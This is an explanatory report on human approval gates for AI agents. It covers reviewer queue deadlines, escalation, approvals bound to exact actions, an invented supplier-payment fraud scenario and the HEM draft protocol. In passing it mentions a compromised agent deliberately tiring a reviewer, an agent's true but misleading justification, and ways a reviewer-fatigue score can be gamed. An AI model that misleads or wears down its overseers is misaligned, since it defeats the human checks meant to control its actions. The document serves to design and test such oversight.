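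Scerri's agents decided for themselves when to hand over control, by calculating the expected cost of each sequence. They handled meetings and lunches, where mistakes did little harm, but some users still wanted a guarantee that particular decisions would come to them. Scerri and colleagues therefore added constraints that the calculation could not override. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that similar calculations could guide modern agents if they account for reversibility, permissions and whether a person is available. It also says that an agent's growing autonomy must not replace the limits its user has chosen.

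Central scheduling can also be more efficient, because an agent that looks only at its own task can't tell how many other agents are waiting for the same person. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no policy that ranks questions separately for each task always minimizes cost, because the best order depends on everything in the queue. In their model, a central controller decides which agents ask and which question the person answers. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's cost was 18 to 31 percent lower on average than that of three common rules for when to ask. The agents asked for missing information rather than permission, so the result supports central scheduling but doesn't show which actions need approval.

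### How staffing sets the deadline

A deadline is useful only if reviewers can usually meet it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, models reviewers as a queue. In the simplest case there is one reviewer, and a standard formula gives the share of requests that wait longer than a time t before he starts on them:

P(wait > t) = (λ ÷ μ) × e^(−(μ − λ) × t)

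λ is the average number of requests arriving per hour, and μ is the number the reviewer can finish per hour. The first factor, λ ÷ μ, is the share of time the reviewer is busy, which is also the chance that a new request has to wait. The second factor shrinks as t grows, but slowly when the reviewer has little spare capacity.

If a review takes 5 minutes on average, μ is 12 per hour. With 10 requests an hour and t set to half an hour, the formula gives 0.833 × e^(−1), so about 31 percent of requests wait more than half an hour. With 6 requests an hour, it gives 0.5 × e^(−3), or about 2.5 percent. Going from 6 to 10 requests an hour therefore makes waits of more than half an hour about 12 times as common.

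| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average wait | Waiting over 30 minutes | Deadline that 95% of answers would meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 2.5% | 30 min |
| 8 | 67% | 10 min | 9% | 45 min |
| 10 | 83% | 25 min | 31% | 90 min |
| 11 | 92% | 55 min | 56% | 3 h |

The last column includes review time because the answer comes at the end of the review. The share of requests still unanswered after a time t is e^(−(μ − λ) × t). With a 30-minute deadline, about 37 percent of requests would time out at 10 requests an hour, and about 5 percent at 6 an hour. At 12 an hour or more, the queue grows without limit, so waits eventually exceed any deadline.

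The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer is always available and takes requests in order, and that every request stays in the queue until the reviewer answers it.

Agents that all start work at nine o'clock break the first assumption, and their bursts of requests lengthen the waits. Requests that expire leave the queue, which shortens the waits for the rest. The reviewer's absences may matter most. Wang, Liu and Wang model a person who is available in each period with a fixed probability. If a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of looking at his requests in any ten-minute period, 51 percent of new requests (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) are still unseen after half an hour, even with no queue.

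Reviewers may also speed up when the queue grows. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of people who check AI output, shows that a careful check causes more total delay when the queue is long, because it holds up every task behind it. Checks become superficial under time pressure, and a manager who sees requests answered on time may not notice.

Besanson compares the average wait with the reversibility window, the time within which somebody can still undo the action without growing costs. If the wait is longer, he considers the review too slow to count as oversight. The comparison is useful but needs two changes for held actions. A held action hasn't happened yet, so the relevant limit is how long it remains worth doing, not how long it can be undone. The average is also too lenient a measure. At 10 requests an hour, the average wait of 25 minutes would fit within a 30-minute limit,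 although nearly a third of requests would wait more than 30 minutes.

When the queue is too slow, adding a second reviewer can cut the average wait by much more than half. At 10 requests an hour, the wait falls from 25 minutes to about 1 minute if both reviewers share one queue, because a request waits only if both are busy. Keeping one reviewer but using an agent that plans around the rules and triggers half as many requests leaves an average wait of 3.6 minutes. Besanson argues that such an agent helps a saturated queue more than a second reviewer does, but his own formula gives the opposite ranking in this example. Halving the requests is probably much cheaper than a second salary, though, and in a large team it would shorten the wait more than adding one person.

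*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. If requests exceed that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Pausing low-priority agents shifts the delay to work that can wait and keeps a burst of minor requests from pushing an important one past its deadline.

### Passing a request on

Escalating an unanswered request to a second reviewer may not get an answer, because that reviewer's time is also limited. If 37 percent of requests expire with the first reviewer and the second is equally busy, about 14 percent (37 percent of 37 percent) expire with both. This assumes that the reviewers' busy times are unrelated. The share will be higher if they attend the same meetings, because they will miss the same requests.

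Escalated requests also slow down whoever receives them. A second reviewer with 6 requests an hour misses a 30-minute deadline 5 percent of the time. If her colleague's escalated requests add about 4 an hour, bringing her total to 10, she misses the deadline 37 percent of the time.

Sharing one queue from the start avoids both stages of waiting, but no one person is responsible for a request. Arcjet warns that a shared channel is read by whoever has time, and its product sends held actions to the named owner of the system, who knows what the agent is for. A reasonable compromise is to give the owner a short first deadline and then open the request to a group. Both deadlines must pass while the action is still useful.

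A manager can approve larger sums but often knows less about the task, so a request escalated to a manager should include the original question and list who has already failed to answer it.

### What current frameworks do

Current advice and software mostly agree that silence should block an action, but differ on how long to wait and what happens to the run:

| Source | If nobody answers | Time limit | Another reviewer |
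|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's advice | Escalate, or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking | Set by the developer | Second reviewers or management |
| Temporal's sample | End with a timeout result; the action doesn't run | 5 minutes by default | Left to the developer as an extension |
| Arcjet's guide | Reject by default | Set by the developer | Routing to a named owner |
| *SARC* | Deny, and end the run | 600 seconds in its purchasing example | Request goes to a group of managers |
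| *UPA* | End the run or keep holding | Set by the organization | Set by the organization |

AWS gives the most complete advice. It tells developers to log when they notified the reviewer, when the reviewer responded and whether the request escalated. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* also recommends monitoring the length of the approval queue. In AWS's workflow service, a timeout can automatically route the request to another reviewer. But the confirmation feature in its agent service has no timeout or escalation rule unless developers build one into their own application.

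Temporal's five-minute timeout suits a demonstration where the tester is at the keyboard. In a company with one reviewer and 10 requests an hour, about 85 percent (e^(−2 × 5/60)) would expire. The timer is well built because it survives crashes and restarts. If a restart reset it, a request could stay open indefinitely, or a veto window could reopen after the reviewer had let it expire.

Besanson's purchasing example holds every order of €50,000 or more for up to ten minutes. If a manager refuses, the agent makes a new plan. If nobody answers, the whole run ends. Silence has harsher consequences than refusal, although it gives the agent less information about what was wrong. Ending the run keeps the agent from trying other approaches while nobody is there to judge them, but it also abandons work unrelated to the order. Saving the run and dropping only the held call would lose less work.

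Other designs wait for an answer without a time limit. *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents, keeps the session intact however long approval takes, and LangChain similarly lets a run pause indefinitely. This suits a personal assistant whose user is both the reviewer and the only person waiting. In a company, the same design doesn't specify who should answer requests assigned to an employee who is on holiday.

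### Running on silence in low-stakes work

The case for letting an action run when nobody answers is strongest where a mistake would do little harm. In the stock example with returns, refusing the action costs nearly ten times as much as running it. A gate that blocks harmless work every lunchtime also gives people a reason to switch it off, which would leave dangerous actions unchecked too. Arcjet accepts automatic approval at the timeout for some low-stakes actions where not acting is worse than acting, as long as a developer chooses it deliberately and records the choice in the code.

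People who work with automation seem to agree. *Automation Management Strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent. Their preference shifted toward automation that acts on its own when the task was less critical, time was short or their workload was high. The last two reasons are less reassuring, because a busy pilot may want the automation to act without him but is also least able to notice its mistakes. In the same survey, 78.2 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them before.

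One reply is that such actions often shouldn't be on hold at all. AWS's tiers include one called "notify", in which a medium-risk action runs at once and a person is told about it, as at level 7. A veto window justifies its delay only if it gives better results than notifying. If the reviewer in the earlier example of the order with returns sees half of the requests in time and objects at the rates of Hossain's ledger group, his justified vetoes save an average of €15 per order (0.5 × 0.758 × €40), while his mistaken ones cost €28 (0.5 × 0.142 × €392), so the shop would do better to let the order run and tell him about it.

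With these figures, H must be between about €3,700 and €29,000 for the veto window to be cheaper than both running the action immediately and refusing it when nobody answers. The exact limits depend on assumed rates and leave out the reviewer's time and the cost of the delay. But the veto window still suits a middle range of harm, and actions described as low-stakes may well fall below that range.

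Besanson objects to treating silence as approval because an overloaded queue would turn the gate into a formality. At 10 requests an hour with a 30-minute window, about 37 percent of the actions would run before the reviewer had finished with them. A burst of requests, which may mean something is going wrong, would raise that share. He also considers approval by default the opposite of what Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, although the article doesn't mention timeouts.

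Small harms also add up. One wrong order with an H of €2,000 does little damage, but an agent that has misread a stock list may place thirty of them overnight. The 2 percent estimate doesn't cover this because it assumes mistakes are independent, while a misread list makes all thirty orders wrong together. A daily limit on the total value of actions that may run without an answer would stop the series early.

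Even with such a limit, the log of a veto window doesn't show whether a silent reviewer agreed or was absent. The gate can distinguish the two by starting the countdown only when the reviewer opens the request. If he opens it and does nothing before the countdown ends, the order goes out. If he never opens it, the gate blocks the order at a second, later deadline.

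## How long does an approval stay valid?

An approval can be out of date by the time the gate uses it. Suppose a reviewer has four hours to decide on the €4,800 payment and approves it after three. By then the bank has stopped taking transfers for the day, so the payment waits until morning. The response deadline only limits how long the task waits for an answer, so a separate approval lifetime limits how long the gate may use that answer.

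The response deadline should be long enough for the reviewer to phone the supplier, but the approval itself should be short-lived, so that the gate doesn't act on Thursday on a decision he made on Monday. If the approval expires before the payment goes through, the gate has to send a new request.

A reviewer who approves a request three hours after it was sent is also relying on three-hour-old facts, unless the screen has updated them. The gate should therefore refresh the facts when the reviewer opens the request and record what it displayed.

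### Same arguments, different target

The action that runs can differ from the one a reviewer approved, and comparing the arguments doesn't reveal every such case. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that asks to change the status of invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The company approves, then blocks the vendor before the change goes through. The call still contains the same invoice number and new status, but the approval no longer reflects what the company wants.

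Saving the call doesn't solve this. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* resumes from a stored copy of the call so that the arguments can't change, but the copy, like any saved run, doesn't reflect what happens after it is saved.

An agent with up-to-date information can still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) reports 30 workflows in which a requirement changed after planning and nothing checked the plan. In 15 of them, the agent carrying out the plan had the new requirement in its memory but took the wrong action because the plan was based on the old one. Software that traced each plan back to the versions it was based on caught the conflict in all 29 trials of each scenario.

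An approval can go stale without anyone interfering. *Approved Too Late* (2026) is about language models that approve changes to self-adjusting software. A change can be acceptable when the model checks it but no longer valid when the software applies it, because the system has kept running in between.

### Binding an approval to what the reviewer saw

Binding ties an approval to one exact action under the conditions the reviewer saw. For the supplier payment, it could work like this:

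1. The gate records the exact arguments and the version of everything the decision depends on, here the invoice and the supplier's record. A version is a number or time stamp that changes whenever someone edits a record.
2. The screen shows the reviewer the arguments and facts from that same record.
3. If he approves, the gate calculates a fingerprint of the record. It stores the fingerprint with the approval, the reviewer's name and the time at which the approval ends. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the string.
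4. Just before execution, the gate calculates the fingerprint again, using the call it is about to release and the current versions.
5. If the fingerprints match and the approval is still valid, the gate marks the approval as used and releases the call.
6. If anything material differs, the gate keeps the action on hold and asks again.

A fingerprint mismatch shows that something changed but not what, so the gate also has to keep the original values. It should convert values to a standard form before fingerprinting them, or "4800" and "4800.00" would produce different fingerprints.

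Even if a check runs one second before execution, the target can change in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes how it recurs in agents' tool calls. EffectMatch, built by Zhang's team, prevents it in a database by locking the relevant tables until the change is saved or undone. EffectMatch can't lock a bank's records, but if the receiving service supports it, a gate can attach a condition to its request, such as "only if the invoice is still unpaid".

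These checks add too little computing time to justify skipping them. In a local simulation of 18 business tasks, EffectMatch typically added about one millisecond, not counting model calls or remote services. Repeating an approval request takes much longer, because a person has to read it.

### One use, and what to do after a lost reply

The gate should mark an approval as used before it releases the call. If it waited for the result, a crash could leave the approval marked as unused after the payment had gone out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) uses this order in a system that lets an agent send a report to one person once. A failed attempt also uses up the permission, because the system may not know whether the report went out.

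Suppose the bank pays the supplier, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives. An agent that tries again may pay €9,600 in total. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the gate attaches to the payment. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The gate has to create the key once and reuse it, because the bank would treat a request with a new key as a new payment.

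Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* gives the example of an employee, Emily, who asks a company assistant for access to a dashboard. She confirms one request, and her confirmation expires if the assistant doesn't use it. If the system saves the request but its reply gets lost, an identical retry returns the original tracking number. A request for another dashboard needs a new confirmation.

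Such a retry needs no new approval because it can't cause a second action. If the receiving service doesn't recognize repeated keys, the gate should look up whether the action happened. EffectMatch blocks dependent work while the outcome is unknown and requires new approval before anyone sends the request again. In one test, all 20 repeated requests caused a second effect when EffectMatch's single-use rule was off, and none did when it was on.

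This caution can delay work that has already succeeded. In 90 test runs, the program stopped after saving the correct result but before recording that it had finished. EffectMatch blocked the next step in all 90, so someone had to reconcile the records.

Some repetitions are harmless. When Zhang and colleagues duplicated a write in 36 runs of business tasks, 27 still ended in the approved state. Marking an invoice as paid a second time leaves it paid, but repeating a transfer moves more money than the reviewer expected.

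### A precedent in European payment rules

European law already ties a payer's authorization to what the payer agreed to. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a payer proves their identity with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code, which the payment provider may accept only once.

For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds "dynamic linking". The provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The provider may accept the code only for that original amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen against alteration, much as a gate must show the reviewer the same record it will check.

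The regulation allows for payments whose amount isn't known in advance. When a card payer agrees to have an exact sum blocked, the code is specific to that sum. For a batch of payments, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees, but not to each payee's share. Banks still have questions about card payments whose final amount is lower or higher than the amount the payer authenticated, and their European federation has asked the European Banking Authority about them.

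The precedent covers binding and single use better than changes in circumstances after approval. If a company blocked a supplier after authorizing a payment to it, neither the amount nor the payee would have changed, so Article 5 alone wouldn't invalidate the payment code. Articles 4 and 5 also set no lifetime for the code. Article 4's five-minute limit applies only to inactivity after a payer logs in to an account.

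### A precedent for the two clocks

A sign-in standard is more useful for time limits. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies CIBA, which lets someone start a transaction on one device and approve it on another, for example by authorizing a shop payment on a phone.

Each request has an identifier that expires, after 120 seconds in the standard's example. The person has to answer before then, and in two of the standard's three delivery modes, the application also has to collect the result by then. If the identifier expires first, the application must make a new request. If the person approves in time, the application receives an access token, a digital key to a service, which has its own expiry time. The identifier's expiry is therefore roughly the deadline for answering, and the token's expiry is roughly when the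 approval ends.

The identifier stops working once the application exchanges it for a token. But the standard doesn't limit the token itself to one use, so a gate for payments needs its own single-use rule.

CIBA's optional "binding message" is a short text, such as "W4SCT", that appears on both devices so that the person can see that they belong to the same transaction. Despite its name, it doesn't bind the approval to an amount or an account number. Ping Identity limits the message to eight characters, too few to describe a payment. ConnectID (2026) instead requires a readable statement of purpose, while IBM provides a separate field for detailed permissions. An agent's gate needs a field like IBM's and has to compare its contents with the call.

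Ping Identity's request expires after two minutes by default and five at most. This time limit suits someone who has just started a payment and is holding the phone, but not a reviewer with a queue of requests.

### Which changes are material?

A change is material if it could reasonably alter the reviewer's answer. Version numbers alone can't identify such changes. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot that an agent wants to put into service. A routine audit entry and a failed quality check both advance the snapshot's version number, but only the failed check makes the action unsafe.

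Suppose someone edits a record every two hours on average, and one edit in 50 is material. If edits arrive at random, the chance of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/2), and the chance of a material one is 1 − e^(−t/100). With 25 minutes between request and execution, a gate with strict binding, which repeats the request after any edit, repeats about 19 percent of its requests, although only 0.4 percent involve a material change. After 24 hours, it repeats nearly all of them, and 21 percent need another review. Strict binding is therefore most wasteful when waits are short, while the danger of ignoring changes grows with the wait.

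Agenra binds approvals very strictly. If the agent recomputes a report summary and gets exactly the same text, the old approval doesn't cover it, because the system treats the result as a new value. This leaves no doubt about what the person approved, but it adds to approval fatigue because the person gets another request that looks identical to the last one.

A loosely bound approval, by contrast, can cover amounts and accounts that the reviewer never saw. Wang and colleagues found that LangChain's pause function and ChatGPT's Actions tie approval to the tool rather than to the exact command.

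A better gate compares the conditions that matter for each type of action. For the supplier's invoice, the rules might be:

| Change before execution | What the gate does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New amount or account number | Asks again | The reviewer approved a different payment |
| Company blocks the supplier | Asks again, with the block as the hold reason | The payment may no longer be allowed |
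| Somebody else pays the invoice | Drops the action | Nothing remains to pay |
| Supplier gets a new postal address | Continues | The payment doesn't use the address |
| Colleague adds a comment | Asks again | The comment may read "Thank you" or "Disputed, do not pay" |

The last rule will cause some needless requests, but a fixed rule can't reliably tell the two comments apart. The company should decide in advance which changes count. If the agent decided, it could dismiss a change it had misunderstood.

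Where some variation is normal, an approval with limits can cover a small correction to the invoice without another request. The payment regulation has a similar rule for repeated payments. A payer must authenticate when setting up or changing a series of payments with the same amount and payee, but the provider may process the later payments without requiring authentication again.

### Late answers, withdrawals and lapsed authority

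A late approval shouldn't revive an expired request, but a late refusal can still be useful if the action hasn't run yet. For example, another reviewer may have approved the action, and it may be waiting for the bank. The gate should then hold the action and show both answers to someone who can settle the disagreement.

Reviewers can also withdraw an approval. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions, records each withdrawal as a signed entry in a log and distributes it to the systems that enforce permissions. If one of those systems hasn't updated its list of withdrawals recently enough, it refuses to act. The design also lets a person approve a denied or escalated action after the fact. This adds an entry to the log and leaves the original refusal in place, so nobody can later make it look as if the action had been permitted from the start.

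A person can withdraw an approval at the same moment the action runs. The gate should keep "used" and "withdrawn" in the same record so that only one can take effect. If the payment has already gone out, the screen has to show this. Recovering the money is a new action that needs its own approval.

A reviewer's authority can end while a request is waiting. Akka's *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?* recommends fixing the list of permitted reviewers when the run pauses, so that a later change in permissions can't silently widen it. Taken literally, this would also let someone answer after moving to another job. In Emily's example, the software checks before granting access that the approver still has authority over the dashboard and that Emily is still eligible. The gate can combine the two approaches by accepting an answer only from someone who was on the original list and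 still has the authority.

A harder case is a manager who approves a €4,800 payment on Monday and changes jobs on Tuesday, before the payment runs. Her decision was valid when she made it, and a routine job change is little reason to doubt it. But the gate may have no record of whether she was promoted or dismissed for fraud. Asking her successor takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile when nobody could recover the money.

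## What does a complete request look like?

The payment and company rules in this example are invented to show how the parts of a request fit together. At 09:12 on a Tuesday, an email in the name of a supplier, Halden Parts, asks the company to use a new bank account. At 09:40, a purchasing clerk enters the new details in the supplier's record. At 14:10, an accounts agent proposes to pay Halden Parts €48,200, using the account number from that record, and the gate holds the payment. The invoice is due at 17:00, and paying late costs €240.

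A poor request would be a single line: "Agent wants to send a payment. Allow?" The reviewer would have to guess the amount and recipient or look them up. Adding the exact arguments would supply both but wouldn't reveal the main risk, which is that the supplier's account number came from an email and was changed only a few hours ago. The amount matches the invoice, and the account matches the supplier's record because the clerk has already updated it, so the reviewer would need the record's history to see the change.

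### The request

| Part | What the reviewer sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hold reason | Payments to bank details less than 30 days old need approval. These changed today at 09:40. A payment to the previous account would not have needed approval. | Payment rule; history of the supplier's record |
| Action | Pay €48,200.00 to Halden Parts, account ending 0417, from the company's main account | The gate's copy of the call |
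| Origin of the account number | Email received at 09:12; a purchasing clerk entered the number at 09:40 | Mail log; history of the supplier's record |
| Earlier payments | 22 since 2023, all to the account ending 8832 | Payment ledger |
| Not confirmed | No record of a call to the supplier about the change | Supplier's contact log |
| Invoice | No. 7731 for €48,200, due today at 17:00; matches the order and the delivery note | Purchasing system |
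| User's instruction | "Pay all approved invoices due this week" (accounts manager, Monday, 08:55) | Stored conversation |
| Can it be undone? | The company can't count on recovering the money once the bank has sent it | Bank's terms |
| Cost of paying late | €240 | Supplier's contract |
| Agent's reason (unverified) | "The invoice is due at 17:00 and the account matches the supplier's record." | Agent |

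Both parts of the agent's reason are true, but the second is misleading because the account matches the record only as a result of the email. A reviewer who reads the hold reason first is less likely to be reassured by the match.

Below the facts, the request lists five courses of action, starting with the easiest to undo:

| Course of action | Button | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Let the finance director decide | Pass on | The payment stays on hold until she answers or the deadline passes |
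| Pay nothing today | Refuse | A late fee of €240; the agent can propose the payment again tomorrow |
| Call the supplier on the number in the 2023 contract, then pay the account they confirm | Approve once, or edit | A few minutes of work; the payment is on time if the supplier picks up |
| Pay the previous account without calling | Edit | The supplier gets the money if that account is still open; if not, the payment will be late |
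| Pay the new account without calling | Approve once | The payment is on time if the account is genuine; up to €48,200 lost if it isn't |

The phone number comes from the contract because a number in the email could belong to the fraudster. The screen doesn't preselect any button. If the reviewer presses "approve once", the screen prompts him to explain how he knows the account belongs to Halden Parts and stores his answer.

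The request ends with its time limits. The head of accounts can answer from 14:10. If he hasn't answered by 15:30, the request also goes to the finance director. If neither has answered by 16:30, no payment goes out. An approval is valid until 17:00 today, for this payment only.

### Why silence means no payment

The company assumes a 5 percent chance that the email is fraudulent. Paying when nobody replies then has an expected cost of 0.05 × €48,200, or €2,410. Not paying has an expected cost of 0.95 × €240, or €228, because the late fee is a loss only if the account is genuine.

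The 5 percent is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Paying when nobody answers would be cheaper only if the chance of fraud were below about 0.5 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, it would be cheaper only if paying late cost more than about €2,540. A late payment could cost that much if Halden Parts stopped deliveries, but the company would then need a second or third person for the agent to ask, rather than a riskier timeout rule.

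The deadlines also have to suit the reviewers' workload. If the head of accounts receives 10 requests an hour and can finish 12, he would miss an 80-minute deadline about 7 percent of the time, according to the queue formula for response deadlines. The half hour between 16:30 and 17:00 leaves time for the gate's last checks and the bank transfer.

### Three ways the afternoon can end

Suppose the head of accounts opens the request at 14:35 and calls the number in the contract. The supplier's bookkeeper tells him the company hasn't changed banks. He presses "edit" and enters the account ending 8832. The gate checks the edited tool call, releases it at 14:50 and sends the agent a record of which account received the money.

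The supplier's record still contains the fraudulent account number, because editing one payment doesn't change the record. The head of accounts has to get it corrected separately. If he forgets, the next invoice will trigger the same hold. After 30 days the rule will no longer apply, and payments to the fraudster will go out without a request.

If the head of accounts is in meetings all afternoon, the request goes to the finance director at 15:30 with a note that he hasn't opened it. She is on a plane, so at 16:30 the gate cancels the payment call, logs the request as expired and unopened, and tells the agent that nobody answered. The agent carries on with the week's other invoices, and Halden Parts can charge its €240. The next morning the agent proposes the payment again, and the new request shows that the invoice is overdue and that nobody has confirmed the account yet. If the finance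 director instead lands early and presses "approve once" at 16:41, the payment isn't made. The screen shows that the request has expired and offers a new one, which leaves her 19 minutes to call the supplier.

In the last version, the change of bank is genuine. The supplier confirms the account ending 0417 by phone, and at 15:05 the head of accounts approves the payment, which then waits for the next transfer run at 15:45. At 15:20 the clerk receives another email and changes the supplier's record again, to an account ending 2290. The approved call still contains 0417, but the approval applies only to the version of the record that the reviewer saw. The gate keeps the payment on hold and sends a new request, which begins: "You approved this payment at 15:05. The supplier's bank details changed again at 15:20."

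He calls again and learns that the supplier sent only the first email. He approves the payment to 0417 a second time, and it goes out at 16:15. The original approval was for the right account, so the check delayed the payment by half an hour without preventing an error. But nothing available to the gate showed this. If the second email had been the supplier's correction of a mistyped number, releasing the payment at 15:45 would have sent €48,200 to the wrong account.

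### How an Internet-Draft specifies the same request

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies such requests as a protocol, field by field. The document is an Internet-Draft (draft-sato-soos-hem), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's proposal, not a standard. Version 07 is dated 5 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. Its header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but the IETF's status page for the June version lists it as an individual draft with no intended RFC status (RFCs are the series in which the IETF publishes its standards). The text is still unsettled. Version 05 had only a placeholder for the timeout model, and version 07 still contains an editing note about whether to restore other missing text.

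Under HEM, a gate outside the agent sends an escalation request to an ordered list of people, and the agent can't change anything in that session until one of them decides. For a payment held under a company rule, the request would include a link to the reason for the rule, the agent's declared goal and its confidence, the action it asked for, the current state of the invoice, and the people to ask. The gate signs the request so the recipient can detect any changes. Services that deliver the request must not shorten or summarize it, so a phone app that reduced it to "Agent wants to send a payment" would break the protocol.

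The required fields don't cover the most important fact about the Halden Parts payment, which is that the account number came from an email that morning. HEM has a context package for evidence, but requires it only when the agent has observed signs of serious harm or a legal violation, such as fraud. Nobody suspects fraud here yet, so a request could follow the protocol and still leave out the email.

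HEM's options package covers a different situation, when a task is running out of budget. In Sato's example, an agent has 45,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) left for a job that needs 95,000. The reviewer can stop the job after the research stage, buy more tokens, or wait seven hours for the budget to reset. A developer could use other fields to add evidence and alternatives to the payment request, but HEM doesn't require a source for each fact, the consequences of a delay, or a label marking the agent's statements as unverified.

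If a request offers two or more options, HEM allows at most five and requires each to have a neutral description of its consequences and a note on whether it can be undone. The order must be random or alphabetical by default, so the Halden Parts list, which puts the mildest option first, would break the rule. Software must also check the descriptions for urgent language and "asymmetric loss framing". This guards against an agent that exaggerates, but the possible losses in the Halden Parts case are unequal, and the check might flag a plain statement that one option risks €48,200 and another €240.

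The possible answers also differ:

| What the reviewer wants | Decision type in HEM |
|---|---|
| Pay the new account | Approve |
| Pay it only under certain conditions | Approve with constraints |
| Pay the previous account instead | Redirect |
| Get more time to reach the supplier | Defer, once per person |
| Stop the agent | Terminate, with a written reason |
| Pay nothing today and let the agent continue | None for an ordinary hold; "deny" exists only for two kinds of request before an action |

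The sixth decision type, "approve with payment", is for buying more resources for a task, not for paying invoices. The lack of a way to refuse is a serious gap, because a reviewer who only wants to stop one payment would have to name another action or end the session. A developer could avoid this by treating the payment as a pre-action confirmation, which allows "deny". But Sato notes that it is still undecided whether "deny" should be its own decision type.

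Like the invented request, HEM does not let silence release this payment. It allows automatic approval of some actions when time runs out, but not of actions held because of company policy or types of action the operator has classed as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, HEM either suspends the invoice until somebody resolves the matter by hand or ends the session. The Halden Parts gate drops only the payment, so the agent can continue with other invoices.

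HEM's time limits apply to each person and don't depend on when the action stops being useful. A reviewer can extend his own limit by up to its original length. If the head of accounts has 80 minutes from 14:10, he could extend his turn to 16:50, leaving the finance director ten minutes before the invoice is due. Unanswered reminders can also end a turn early. By default, HEM sends the first reminder after five minutes of inactivity and moves on to the next person after three go unanswered. The head of accounts could therefore lose the request during a half-hour meeting, long before 15:30.

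HEM also has protections that the invented request lacks. The gate checks an approved action against company policy once more, and an approval can't override a ban. It also tries to detect tired reviewers with a readiness score from 0 to 1, which is a weighted average of five signals:

- how fast the reviewer answers;
- how varied the answers are;
- how often he writes the recommended reasons;
- how long he has worked;
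- signs of emotional strain.

If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another sign of haste, such as three approvals in a row in under 10 seconds each, the gate stops accepting approvals from the reviewer for 30 minutes by default.

This score is easy to get around. A reviewer who approves everything within three seconds, early in the day and with no signs of strain, scores 0.35 under the default weights if he never writes reasons. Pasting the same sentence each time raises his score to 0.55, which lets him continue, because HEM doesn't allow the gate to judge the quality of a reason. Sato also makes an exception when more than 40 percent of the requests behind a low score came from one agent session within 15 minutes, since a compromised agent could tire a reviewer on purpose. A reviewer who serves a single busy agent might never get a break.

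HEM protects against reuse of an approval but not against later changes to the facts it was based on. The gate must reject and log any further decision on a closed request. The reviewer's signature covers the request's identifier and the decision but not the payment details, so anyone relying on the approval must also check the gate's signature on the request. An ordinary approval has no expiry time, and HEM doesn't require the gate to compare the supplier's record with the version the reviewer saw. So in the third ending, the payment would have gone out at 15:45 unless the company's own policy checked for recent changes.

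### How to test the request

The longer Halden Parts request contains facts that the one-line version lacks, but only a test can show whether it helps this company's reviewers catch more fraud. To run one, a team can mix seeded cases, which are requests whose right answer it already knows, into the reviewers' ordinary work. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends this where natural errors are too rare to study, and compares it to the simulated abnormal events used in requalification at nuclear reactors. The gate must be unable to pay a seeded invoice, even if the reviewer approves it.

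Several people should agree on the right answers first. For *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled the risk of 125 agent actions by hand and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means full agreement). Leaving out disputed cases makes the scoring fairer but the test easier than real work.

The seeded cases should be about as rare as real fraud, because people miss a far larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of trials with a target from 50 to 1 percent quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox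 and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of real targets in cancer screening and baggage checks at well below 1 percent. These results are a good reason to distrust a test in which half of the requests are unsafe, although searching an image isn't the same as reading a payment request. Hossain and colleagues, whose own experiment had that split, ask for studies that vary it.

If unsafe requests are as rare in a test as in real work, the test needs a very large number of requests. At a rate of 1 percent, a team needs 5,000 requests to get 50 unsafe ones. If reviewers approve 12 of those 50, the true unsafe approval rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 36 percent. Comparing two similar screens takes even more requests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Hossain's log and ledger (32.5 and 24.2 percent), a team would need about 460 unsafe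 requests per screen, which means 46,000 requests for each screen. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. A small team could compare screens in separate sessions with many unsafe requests, then plant occasional unsafe requests in daily work to estimate how many reviewers approve.

Planting test cases may not make reviewers more attentive. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials (planted targets) did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Catch trials could still be better than a single check, but for a payment this large, a second reviewer may help more than another planted test.

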